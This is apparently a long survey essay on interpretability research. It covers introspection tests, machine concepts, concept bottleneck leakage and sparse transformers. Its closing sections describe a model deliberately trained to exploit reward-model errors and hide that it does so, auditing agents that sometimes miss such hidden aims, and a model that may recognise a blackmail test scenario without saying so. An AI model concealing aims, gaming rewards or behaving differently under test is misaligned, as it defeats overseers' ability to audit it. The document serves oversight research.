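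A model's report about its internal state is easier to check when researchers have set part of that state themselves. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude models that he might inject a thought into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. In some trials he then added a vector for a particular concept, obtained by comparing the model's activations on different words. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected something and name the concept before the injection had visibly affected its text, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

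Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. Weaker injections went unnoticed, and stronger ones tended to garble the model's answers. The successes weren't lucky guesses, because the released models almost never claimed to detect an injection when there was none. But even under favourable conditions, models usually failed to report an injection that was present.

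A second experiment tested whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour depend on its earlier internal states. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it. This is evidence that the model's answers drew on its internal states, and that its explanations could be false.

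Gurnee and colleagues later used an easier version of the injection test, in which the model's reply already began with a claim to have detected a thought and the model only had to name it. Injecting a single J-lens direction led Sonnet 4.5 to name the right concept in just over half the trials. Injecting the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-space rarely worked, even at several times the strength. They also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents from one position to another. Disabling these heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads didn't lower it.

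### Can a model learn to explain itself?

These tests relied on whatever ability to introspect the models had already picked up. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to do it. They used existing interpretability methods to work out the right answers to three kinds of question:

- What does this feature stand for?
- How would the output change if we altered this internal state?
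- Which parts of the prompt influenced the answer?

After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to a useful extent. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model did, even a much more capable one. This suggests that models have some privileged access to their own internals. Part of the advantage may be that a model reads activations more easily when they are in its own format, which is a weaker ability than noticing its own computations as they happen.

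Given this result, the claim that a model "cannot" report something may be true only of the model as currently trained. But training of this kind teaches a model to predict what an interpretability method would find, including the method's mistakes. It can make explanations easier to produce and more widely available without making them more accurate than the methods they came from.

### Unreported or indescribable?

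Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it adds, but the correct account takes only a few sentences. We therefore cannot infer from a model's failure to report its method whether people can describe it. People can also describe much of what lies outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues sorted sparse autoencoder features by how closely they matched a few J-lens directions, those that matched least were mostly about grammar and formatting. One was active on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another on the variable in a loop that counts down. We can easily describe both, although neither had a sensible word in its readout.

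The share of variance outside the J-space is therefore a poor measure of how much cannot be described. Some of that variance comes from features like these, which researchers have already labelled. Some comes from ordinary concepts such as "soccer", which the model can name even though the larger part of its representation of them lies outside the J-space. Nobody has worked out what everything in that part does. There may also be features that neither the model nor researchers have been able to describe, perhaps because current tools are too weak, the description would be too long, or people have no matching concept.

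## Can a model use distinctions for which people have no concept?

If nobody can describe a feature, it may stand for a distinction that people don't make. Pierucci and colleagues claim that language models may contain stable features that affect what the model does but match no adequate human concept. They call these features xeno-representations, from the Greek for "stranger".

Having no concept for something could mean three different things:

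- People may only lack a word. Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). English uses "blue" for both, but English speakers can see the difference.
- People may be able to learn the distinction from examples but not to define it briefly. The line between games and other activities, in Wittgenstein's example, is like this.
- People may be unable to learn the distinction at all.

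When describing a network, we could introduce a word for a distinction that has none, and use examples where we lack a definition. But if nobody could learn a distinction, no human reader would understand the part of the description that relied on it. Pierucci and colleagues don't always separate these cases. They write of concepts that people are incapable of representing, but their definition covers anything outside the concepts people have now, and they hope researchers will come to understand some of them.

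### Locating without interpreting

Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can say where it is, detect when it is active, and change it with reproducible effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it stands for. Suppose a direction in a model's activations is strongly active on certain mathematical proofs, pieces of music and conversations. Increasing it changes the model's choice of words, and suppressing it removes the effect. Researchers could number this direction and study it for years without learning what the proofs, music and conversations have in common.

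A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give weak or unstable accounts of it, although the structure itself is stable.

The second criterion rules out structures that only look important. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary tracked readable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation. They also recommend comparing each intervention with a random change of the same size, and confirming any effect on new data. Someone who searches through many structures and possible effects will find some striking pairs by chance.

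The third criterion is harder to use because it depends on how good the methods are. Concept Lens, for example, often missed a phrase because it hadn't generated that phrase as a candidate. Labels would also be unstable for a direction that mixed two ordinary properties, such as legal language and mentions of Spain, since each label would fit only some of the examples. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a representation could have a clear causal role and later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

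So far this is a research plan. Pierucci and colleagues report no representation that meets all three criteria, and their examples are hypothetical. One, the "echoid", would make words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of their spelling. They concede that people could describe it completely. In a harder example, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected final chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An expectation is overturned" fits all four, but the model might be using a more precise relation. People might well learn that relation too, since they often refine a loose concept once they have enough cases to compare.

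### Finding only what we can name

Networks could organise information in enormously many ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts in them, such as sentiment, location, truthfulness and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They attribute the familiar findings to the methods, most of which can only find what someone has already named. A probe needs labelled examples, methods that compare activations need pairs of texts that differ in a chosen property, and searches for a personality trait usually start with a written description of it.

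This argument seems right about those methods. If we search only for familiar distinctions, we learn little from our successes about how many unfamiliar ones there are. Sparse autoencoders don't begin with a list of labels, but researchers commonly judge them by whether their entries can be given sensible labels afterwards. The entries nobody can label could include distinctions people don't make, but also noise, mixtures of ordinary properties and fragments of larger structures. A natural language autoencoder can only describe an activation in words. If the activation held something for which there was no word, the verbalizer would probably describe the nearest familiar thing.

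A model can represent a familiar concept in an unfamiliar format, so an unfamiliar format is not evidence that people lack the concept. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks using a curve that represents an ordinary count of characters.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence about whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, reached a superhuman level by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the network without deciding in advance what to look for, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

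They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were only 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Any concept that explained the disagreement was therefore likely to be one that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that the search chose with sequences it rejected. They then looked for a vector, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose dot product with the activations was higher along the chosen sequence than along the rejected ones. For example, suppose the activations were (2, 5) and then (3, 6) along the chosen sequence, and (2, 1) and then (3, 2) along a rejected one. The vector (0, 1) would meet the condition, because its dot products are 5 and 6 along the chosen sequence and 1 and 2 along the rejected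 one. When the purpose of a plan was to prevent something, they reversed the comparison.

This produced many vectors, some of which stood for well-known ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
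- **Is it new?** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

Together, these steps left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts over three rounds, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a definition for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

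| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The total score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the concepts shows why they are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which made it worthwhile, several moves later, to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, usually counted as worth three points less. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had still been on its original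 square.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive aims. They acknowledge that this description may not fully capture the concept, and that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. A player who read only the description would probably not find the bishop move. But the grandmaster who studied the examples improved from none out of four to two out of four on this concept.

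The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. With about four puzzles per concept, a few lucky or unlucky answers could change it. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. When they tested the filter on networks, they compared networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, though it would have helped to separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A player can also find the right move for a reason other than the concept.

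There is also some doubt about how new the concepts were. The filter showed that they fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may understand ideas that they rarely use in games. The grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching. Still, they called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", which suggests that they were learning to combine ideas in ways they wouldn't normally consider.

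### New words for people and machines

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts by example to avoid putting them into words. Been Kim, one of the team, has also argued for the alternative of coining new words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes words for concepts that machines use and people don't, and words for teaching machines precise human concepts.

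Words are useful partly because people can combine them. If English had no word for "house", we would need a long description each time we mentioned one, and a longer one for a houseboat or a courthouse. A new word can also keep us from assuming that a model's concept matches ours. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

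They consider the objection that we can always combine existing words into longer descriptions, so we don't need new ones. They agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. Their case for new words therefore rests on brevity and ease of use, and is compatible with the view that people could in principle describe everything a model represents. They also acknowledge that a new name doesn't give people an understanding of the concept. It lets researchers refer to the concept, which Pierucci and colleagues call locating, but a person still has to learn what the name means.

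Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim created new words for a language model by adding a token to its vocabulary for each word and adjusting only that token's starting vector until prompts containing the word produced the desired kind of answer. One word controlled the length of answers, and another made them more varied. They created a third for what the model treats as a good answer, to help people see what that is.

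In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended the method to flattery, incorrect answers and more complex concepts. They also asked the model what its new words meant, and it described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They tested such descriptions by putting them into a model's prompt and measuring whether they had the intended effect on the answers, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

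Some descriptions passed this test although they made little sense to people. The researchers call them "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to a human reader but cause similar behaviour in the model. They show a real mismatch between people and models, and also a weakness of the test. A language model reads the descriptions in a plug-in evaluation, as in a natural language autoencoder, so a description can work well without telling a person anything.

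These experiments are only indirect evidence that models have concepts of their own. Flattery, length and incorrect answers are all human concepts that the researchers chose to teach. A machine-only synonym might point to a category that the model uses and we don't, or it might be a quirk of training, in which an ordinary word happens to push the model's activations in a useful direction.

### How much overlap should we expect?

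People and language models are likely to share many concepts, because models learn mostly from text that people wrote and are then trained further on human instructions and preferences. A category that people use often, such as *French* or *apology*, is a strong pattern in that text, so a model that learns it will predict the text better.

A model can also learn human concepts without human data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations of AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. People and AlphaZero probably share these concepts because they had to solve the same problem, and some ideas are useful to any strong player.

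The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is a broader version of this argument. It holds that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Pierucci and colleagues report that a later analysis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić weakened the evidence for this. After correcting for the effect of model size on the measurements, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much less similarity between models in the overall arrangement of representations, although the same items were still close neighbours in different models. For example, two models might both place cats near lions, but one might place cats closer to bridges than to sonnets while the other does the reverse.

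Even full agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept. We should expect many models to learn a distinction that helps to predict text, even if it is too complicated for people to notice.

The arguments for expecting some unfamiliar concepts vary in strength:

- Networks can approximate an extremely wide range of functions, and nothing in the mathematics requires their intermediate steps to make sense to people. This shows that unfamiliar distinctions are possible, but not that training produces them.
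- Some models learn from signals that people have few words for, such as readings from chemical sensors or the shapes of odour molecules. But we can have a concept of something we can't perceive, as we do of ultraviolet light.
- AI agents that train together can develop their own codes. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues in which agents did almost perfectly at a task using messages that people found hard to interpret. A code that nobody can read may still carry an ordinary message, though.
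- Superhuman systems must be doing something that people don't do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap in concepts to widen as systems improve. This is the strongest argument, but a system can also win by calculating further with familiar concepts.

The chess study supports the last of these arguments best, because its filters selected ideas that human games lacked and the grandmasters found some of the moves surprising. Language models probably use many human concepts and some that have no word or short definition. Nobody knows how large the second group is. It may be small in ordinary conversation and much larger in fields where models surpass people, which are also the fields where it is hardest to check what they are doing.

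### Could a concept be impossible to learn?

None of this evidence shows that a model uses a distinction that people couldn't learn. The chess study was unlikely to find one, because it discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples. Many of the rejected 97.6% may have been familiar ideas or meaningless vectors, so they can't all be counted as unlearnable concepts. The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13 concepts, but they saw few puzzles and had little time, so this is weak evidence that people can't learn those concepts.

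It is also unclear what counts as learning a concept. With enough time, a person could work through a network's arithmetic on paper and find out whether a given state has some property, but we wouldn't normally say that they had grasped the concept. It seems more reasonable to require that they can recognise new cases fairly quickly and use the distinction in their own thinking. By that standard, perhaps nobody could learn a distinction that depends on hundreds of small pieces of evidence at once, even though each piece is easy to understand.

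Researchers could look for such a distinction by keeping the concepts that a network learns easily from examples but experts don't. They could confirm by intervention that the original system uses these concepts, and give the experts much more time, feedback and different kinds of explanation. If the experts still couldn't recognise new cases, that would be evidence of a concept they can't learn, but not proof, because a better teacher or a well-chosen new word might still help.

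## Can a network be built so that a readable description leaves nothing out?

A network can be built this way if its task is simple enough for a person to program. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, mention Tracr, a 2023 tool that turns a program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. The program is a readable description of the network, and it leaves nothing out because Tracr builds the weights from the program alone. But people mostly train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. For these tasks, researchers still use training but restrict what it can produce, hoping for networks whose working parts people can name. These restrictions usually reduce performance somewhat, and the named parts may still carry information that their names don't cover.

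### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model must compute its answer from scores for concepts that people chose in advance. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the design in 2020. To identify a bird in a photograph, for example, one part of the model scores concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized" between 0 and 1. A second part predicts the species from these scores alone. Someone who notices a wrong score can correct it and see whether the prediction changes.

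Even a perfect concept bottleneck would let us describe only the second part of the computation, from concepts to output. That part can be simple enough to read, but the first part is an ordinary network, and the concept names don't explain how it gets from pixels to "black wings".

The scores themselves can also carry more than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Developers often train both parts together to minimise

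λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the answer)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 both mean that a concept is probably absent, so the model can use the difference between them to convey something else. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrated this with two concepts and a task whose answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. When λ was 0.01, the score for the first concept strongly predicted both the second concept and the answer.

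We can see how this works with made-up scores for the first concept:

| First concept | Second concept | Answer | Score for the first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| present | either | yes | 0.9 |

If we count anything above 0.5 as "present", every score is correct. But the score also reveals the answer. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, knowing whether the first concept is present provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the score provides all 0.81 bits. Parisini and colleagues call this extra information about the answer concepts-task leakage, and extra information about other concepts interconcept leakage.

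Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case, a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, so the model may encode this in its score for how aggressive the tumour looks. A doctor who corrected that score would unknowingly change what the model had recorded about the spread.

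Some newer designs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score, which improves accuracy but allows more leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a model with concept vectors. It was only 0.002 for a design called ECBM, because ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its named concepts to predict the answer.

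### How complete is a set of concepts?

Developers can stop most leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if developers also train the two parts separately, because the first part's training then doesn't favor encoding anything about the answer. Rounding alone may not be enough, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no values but still happens. When both parts train together, for instance, the model could learn to mark a concept wrongly whenever that helped it reach the right answer.

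If the list of concepts is too short, a model without leaks will be less accurate. In 2020 Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score for measuring whether a set of concepts is sufficient to recover a model's predictions:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a model chooses among ten species and is right 90% of the time, while random guessing would be right 10% of the time. If the best predictor we can train on the concept scores alone is right 70% of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75.

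A completeness score of 1 would not make the concepts a complete description of the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, the concept-based predictor could match that accuracy but make its mistakes on different photographs, and so disagree with the model on up to 20% of them. The predictor might also combine the concepts in a way that the model doesn't. And if the concept scores are graded, they can leak information that the concepts' names don't mention, which raises the completeness score and can make the concepts look sufficient.

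*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a stricter condition, under which the input should add almost no information about the right answer once we know the concepts. Real lists of concepts rarely meet it. For instance, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list lacks "scales". In tests on bird photographs, shortening the list of concepts lowered accuracy most for the designs that limit leakage.

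Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that we should accept some leakage if correcting the concepts still improves the model's answers, and proposes training models with this in mind. This seems sensible if the goal is an accurate model that experts can correct. But the description is then incomplete, because the concept scores don't show everything that influenced the answer.

### Language models with few connections

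Nobody could list in advance all the concepts a language model needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead limited the number of connections in a model and looked at which concepts it learned. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually increased the share of zeros until the sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many units.

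The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing quotations has only nine connections. An early layer computes two values, one showing that a token is a quotation mark and the other whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This is close to a complete description of how the circuit does the task. But the circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so this account leaves out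 32, which may matter for other text.

Another description was good enough to predict a mistake. A model chose whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a simplified version of this calculation, two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so the model should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, and the model wrongly closed them with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

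Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Adding more weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improved prediction and made the circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives this as the limit. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3 and to look for the same circuits in larger models.

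They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for "type of quotation mark" and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. This suggests that a sparse model could help explain a dense one, but the results are preliminary and cover only two simple tasks.

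### What the small circuits leave out

The name of a circuit's part doesn't always capture all the information the part carries. Gao and colleagues restricted every part of a circuit to two values, in effect "on" and "off". Some circuits still worked, but others relied on how strongly a part was active. One part in the bracket circuit, for example, had different levels for text outside a list, in a list and in a list within a list. We can describe three levels in words, but other parts changed continuously as the text went on.

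A circuit can also be small and readable without being what the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same search for a circuit that completed sentences with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule the model had no reason to learn. The search found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time and had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". By deleting the right combination of parts, the search could apparently produce behaviour that the full model didn't have.

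In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person also gives the right answer. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits used the opposite-gender rule, while the full model must have been doing something else.

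Drori concludes that the search method is at fault, and that the results are little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea. Drori's search also set the deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, in which the deleted parts take values from other text instead of their average.

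Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether each individual weight, rather than each circuit, has a short description. They removed one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%.

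In the strictest test, which used ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed. The fairest comparison is between two models that Drori trained with the same design and data. In the sparse model 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity clearly helps, but for most of the weights that have any effect, the method still found no short description that passed. Some of these weights may have a short description that the method couldn't express, because its rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings.

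Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of all weights in a sparse model are explained if we include the zeros. This is true, but it makes the model seem better understood than it is. If a model has 10,000 weights and is 99% sparse, 9,900 of them are zero. If 15% of the remaining 100 have a description, we have explained 99% of all the weights but still don't know when 85 of the 100 working ones matter. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

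### Training a model so that others can check it

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, aims for something more modest, which is to make selected facts about an activation easy to check. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during training. Each of them reads the activation at one layer and tries to detect a chosen piece of content, such as whether a particular word appeared recently. The model then trains to minimise

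(error in predicting the next token) + w × (error of the classifiers)

so it learns to keep the chosen content where a simple classifier can find it. Dingeto then trains new probes from scratch to check that the content is there, in case the model and the original classifiers have merely adapted to each other.

Dingeto trained the small Pythia-160M model further in this way. A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a text containing the word higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

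| Training | Probe's AUC | Increase in prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77–0.80 | none |
| RECAP with 64 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| RECAP with 512 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An increase of 0.010 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true increase could be zero. With 512 words, the probability is 13% to 18% lower. That is a large reduction for recording whether 512 words are present, perhaps because this model's activations have only 768 dimensions. In a toy model of template sentences, the increase was just 0.001 nats.

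The probes can then check an NLA's descriptions. When Dingeto trained a new NLA on the 64-word model, 44% of the words it named were in the text, compared with 6% for the model with ordinary training. Most of its claims were false, but a probe could usually identify the false ones. Dingeto also altered descriptions to include false words, selecting ones that kept the reconstruction score high. The probe on the RECAP model detected these with an AUC of 0.95, while the one on the ordinary model was no better than guessing. For words outside the chosen set, RECAP gave no advantage.

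Dingeto had first tried a more ambitious approach in the toy model, training it so that its activations became more like their own reconstructions. The match improved because the model discarded the information that the reconstructions missed, which left less to describe. New probes could no longer find content that had been there before.

RECAP doesn't restrict what else an activation can hold, so the activation can carry as much unnamed information as before. RECAP also shows that the model stores the chosen content, but not that the model uses it. In Dingeto's tests, changing the activation at the layer in question barely affected the model's behaviour. Within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers, the content also becomes harder to find, so developers would have to keep training with them.

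### Making a network describe its own work

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, tried to make a symbolic description part of the network's computation. They trained a small transformer to fill in the missing squares of simple patterned boards. A second network turned the transformer's last internal state into a short sequence of learned symbols, and the transformer had to rebuild the whole board from those symbols alone. The symbols came to match features of the boards almost one to one, though a person still had to work out what each symbol meant.

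When the transformer rebuilds the board from the sentence, the sentence carries all the information. But by then the transformer has already filled in the missing squares once without using any sentence. Language models that write out their reasoning have a similar gap, because they do a lot of computation between one written word and the next. A designer could close the gap in Ferry and colleagues' network by allowing only answers that come from the sentence. The network would then lose whatever the sentence couldn't express, just as a strict concept bottleneck can't recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales". The steps that produce the sentence would also still have no description.

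## What can overseers conclude from an incomplete explanation?

No large language model has a complete human-readable description, so overseers have to work with partial explanations. They can do more with what an explanation mentions than with what it doesn't. If they read that a model is trying to fool whoever grades its work, they can inspect the code it wrote, rerun the task with a different prompt or search its training data. If the description doesn't mention graders, the model may have had no such aim, or the description may have left it out.

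A tool's failure to find something is good evidence that it is absent only when we know that the tool rarely misses it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and that a tool flags half of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. Of the 95 flagged models, 50 have a hidden aim, so a flag raises the probability of one from 10% to 53%, and auditors can then investigate. For the 905 unflagged models, the probability falls only to 5.5%. If the tool flagged 99 of the 100 models with hidden aims, the probability for an unflagged model would fall to about 0.1%.

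### Looking for a planted aim

In the best-controlled test of NLAs as auditing tools, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a known hidden aim. Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

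The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across runs, it had different combinations of an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. To win, it had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

With an NLA, the agent could win without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical win, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. The NLA also helped when the agent could search all the training data. It didn't help when the agent could search only the pretraining corpus, the text from the first stage of training, where a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help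 in any of these settings. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

This result shows that an NLA can reveal a hidden aim, but the same experiments show that it can easily miss one. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described particular habits but never mentioned the reward models. An auditor who had only one of those NLAs, and who took the omission as evidence that the model had no hidden aim, would have been wrong. With an unfamiliar model, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

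It is also unclear whether the NLA's clue came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held traces of the invented documents. An auditor can use the clue either way.

Simpler tools have done better in other audits. Denamganaï reports that on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, the best tools for questioning a model from outside outperformed tools that read its internals. Some of the tools that read internals worked well alone but failed when an auditing agent had to use them.

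### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Developers test how a model behaves before they release it. If the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also recognise one without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unverbalized evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

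For a broader measurement, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of many responses and had another model grade the NLA's description of each token. They counted a response as aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected anything.

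Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried, although several of the differences could have been chance. Measured awareness rose when they added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it.

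Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that it needn't be a belief about being tested, because a state that detected artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to all of these changes in the same way. This is a fair objection to the wording of the NLA's descriptions, but it matters less for the developer's next decision. Either kind of state could make the model behave differently in tests, and more realistic tests would be a sensible response to both.

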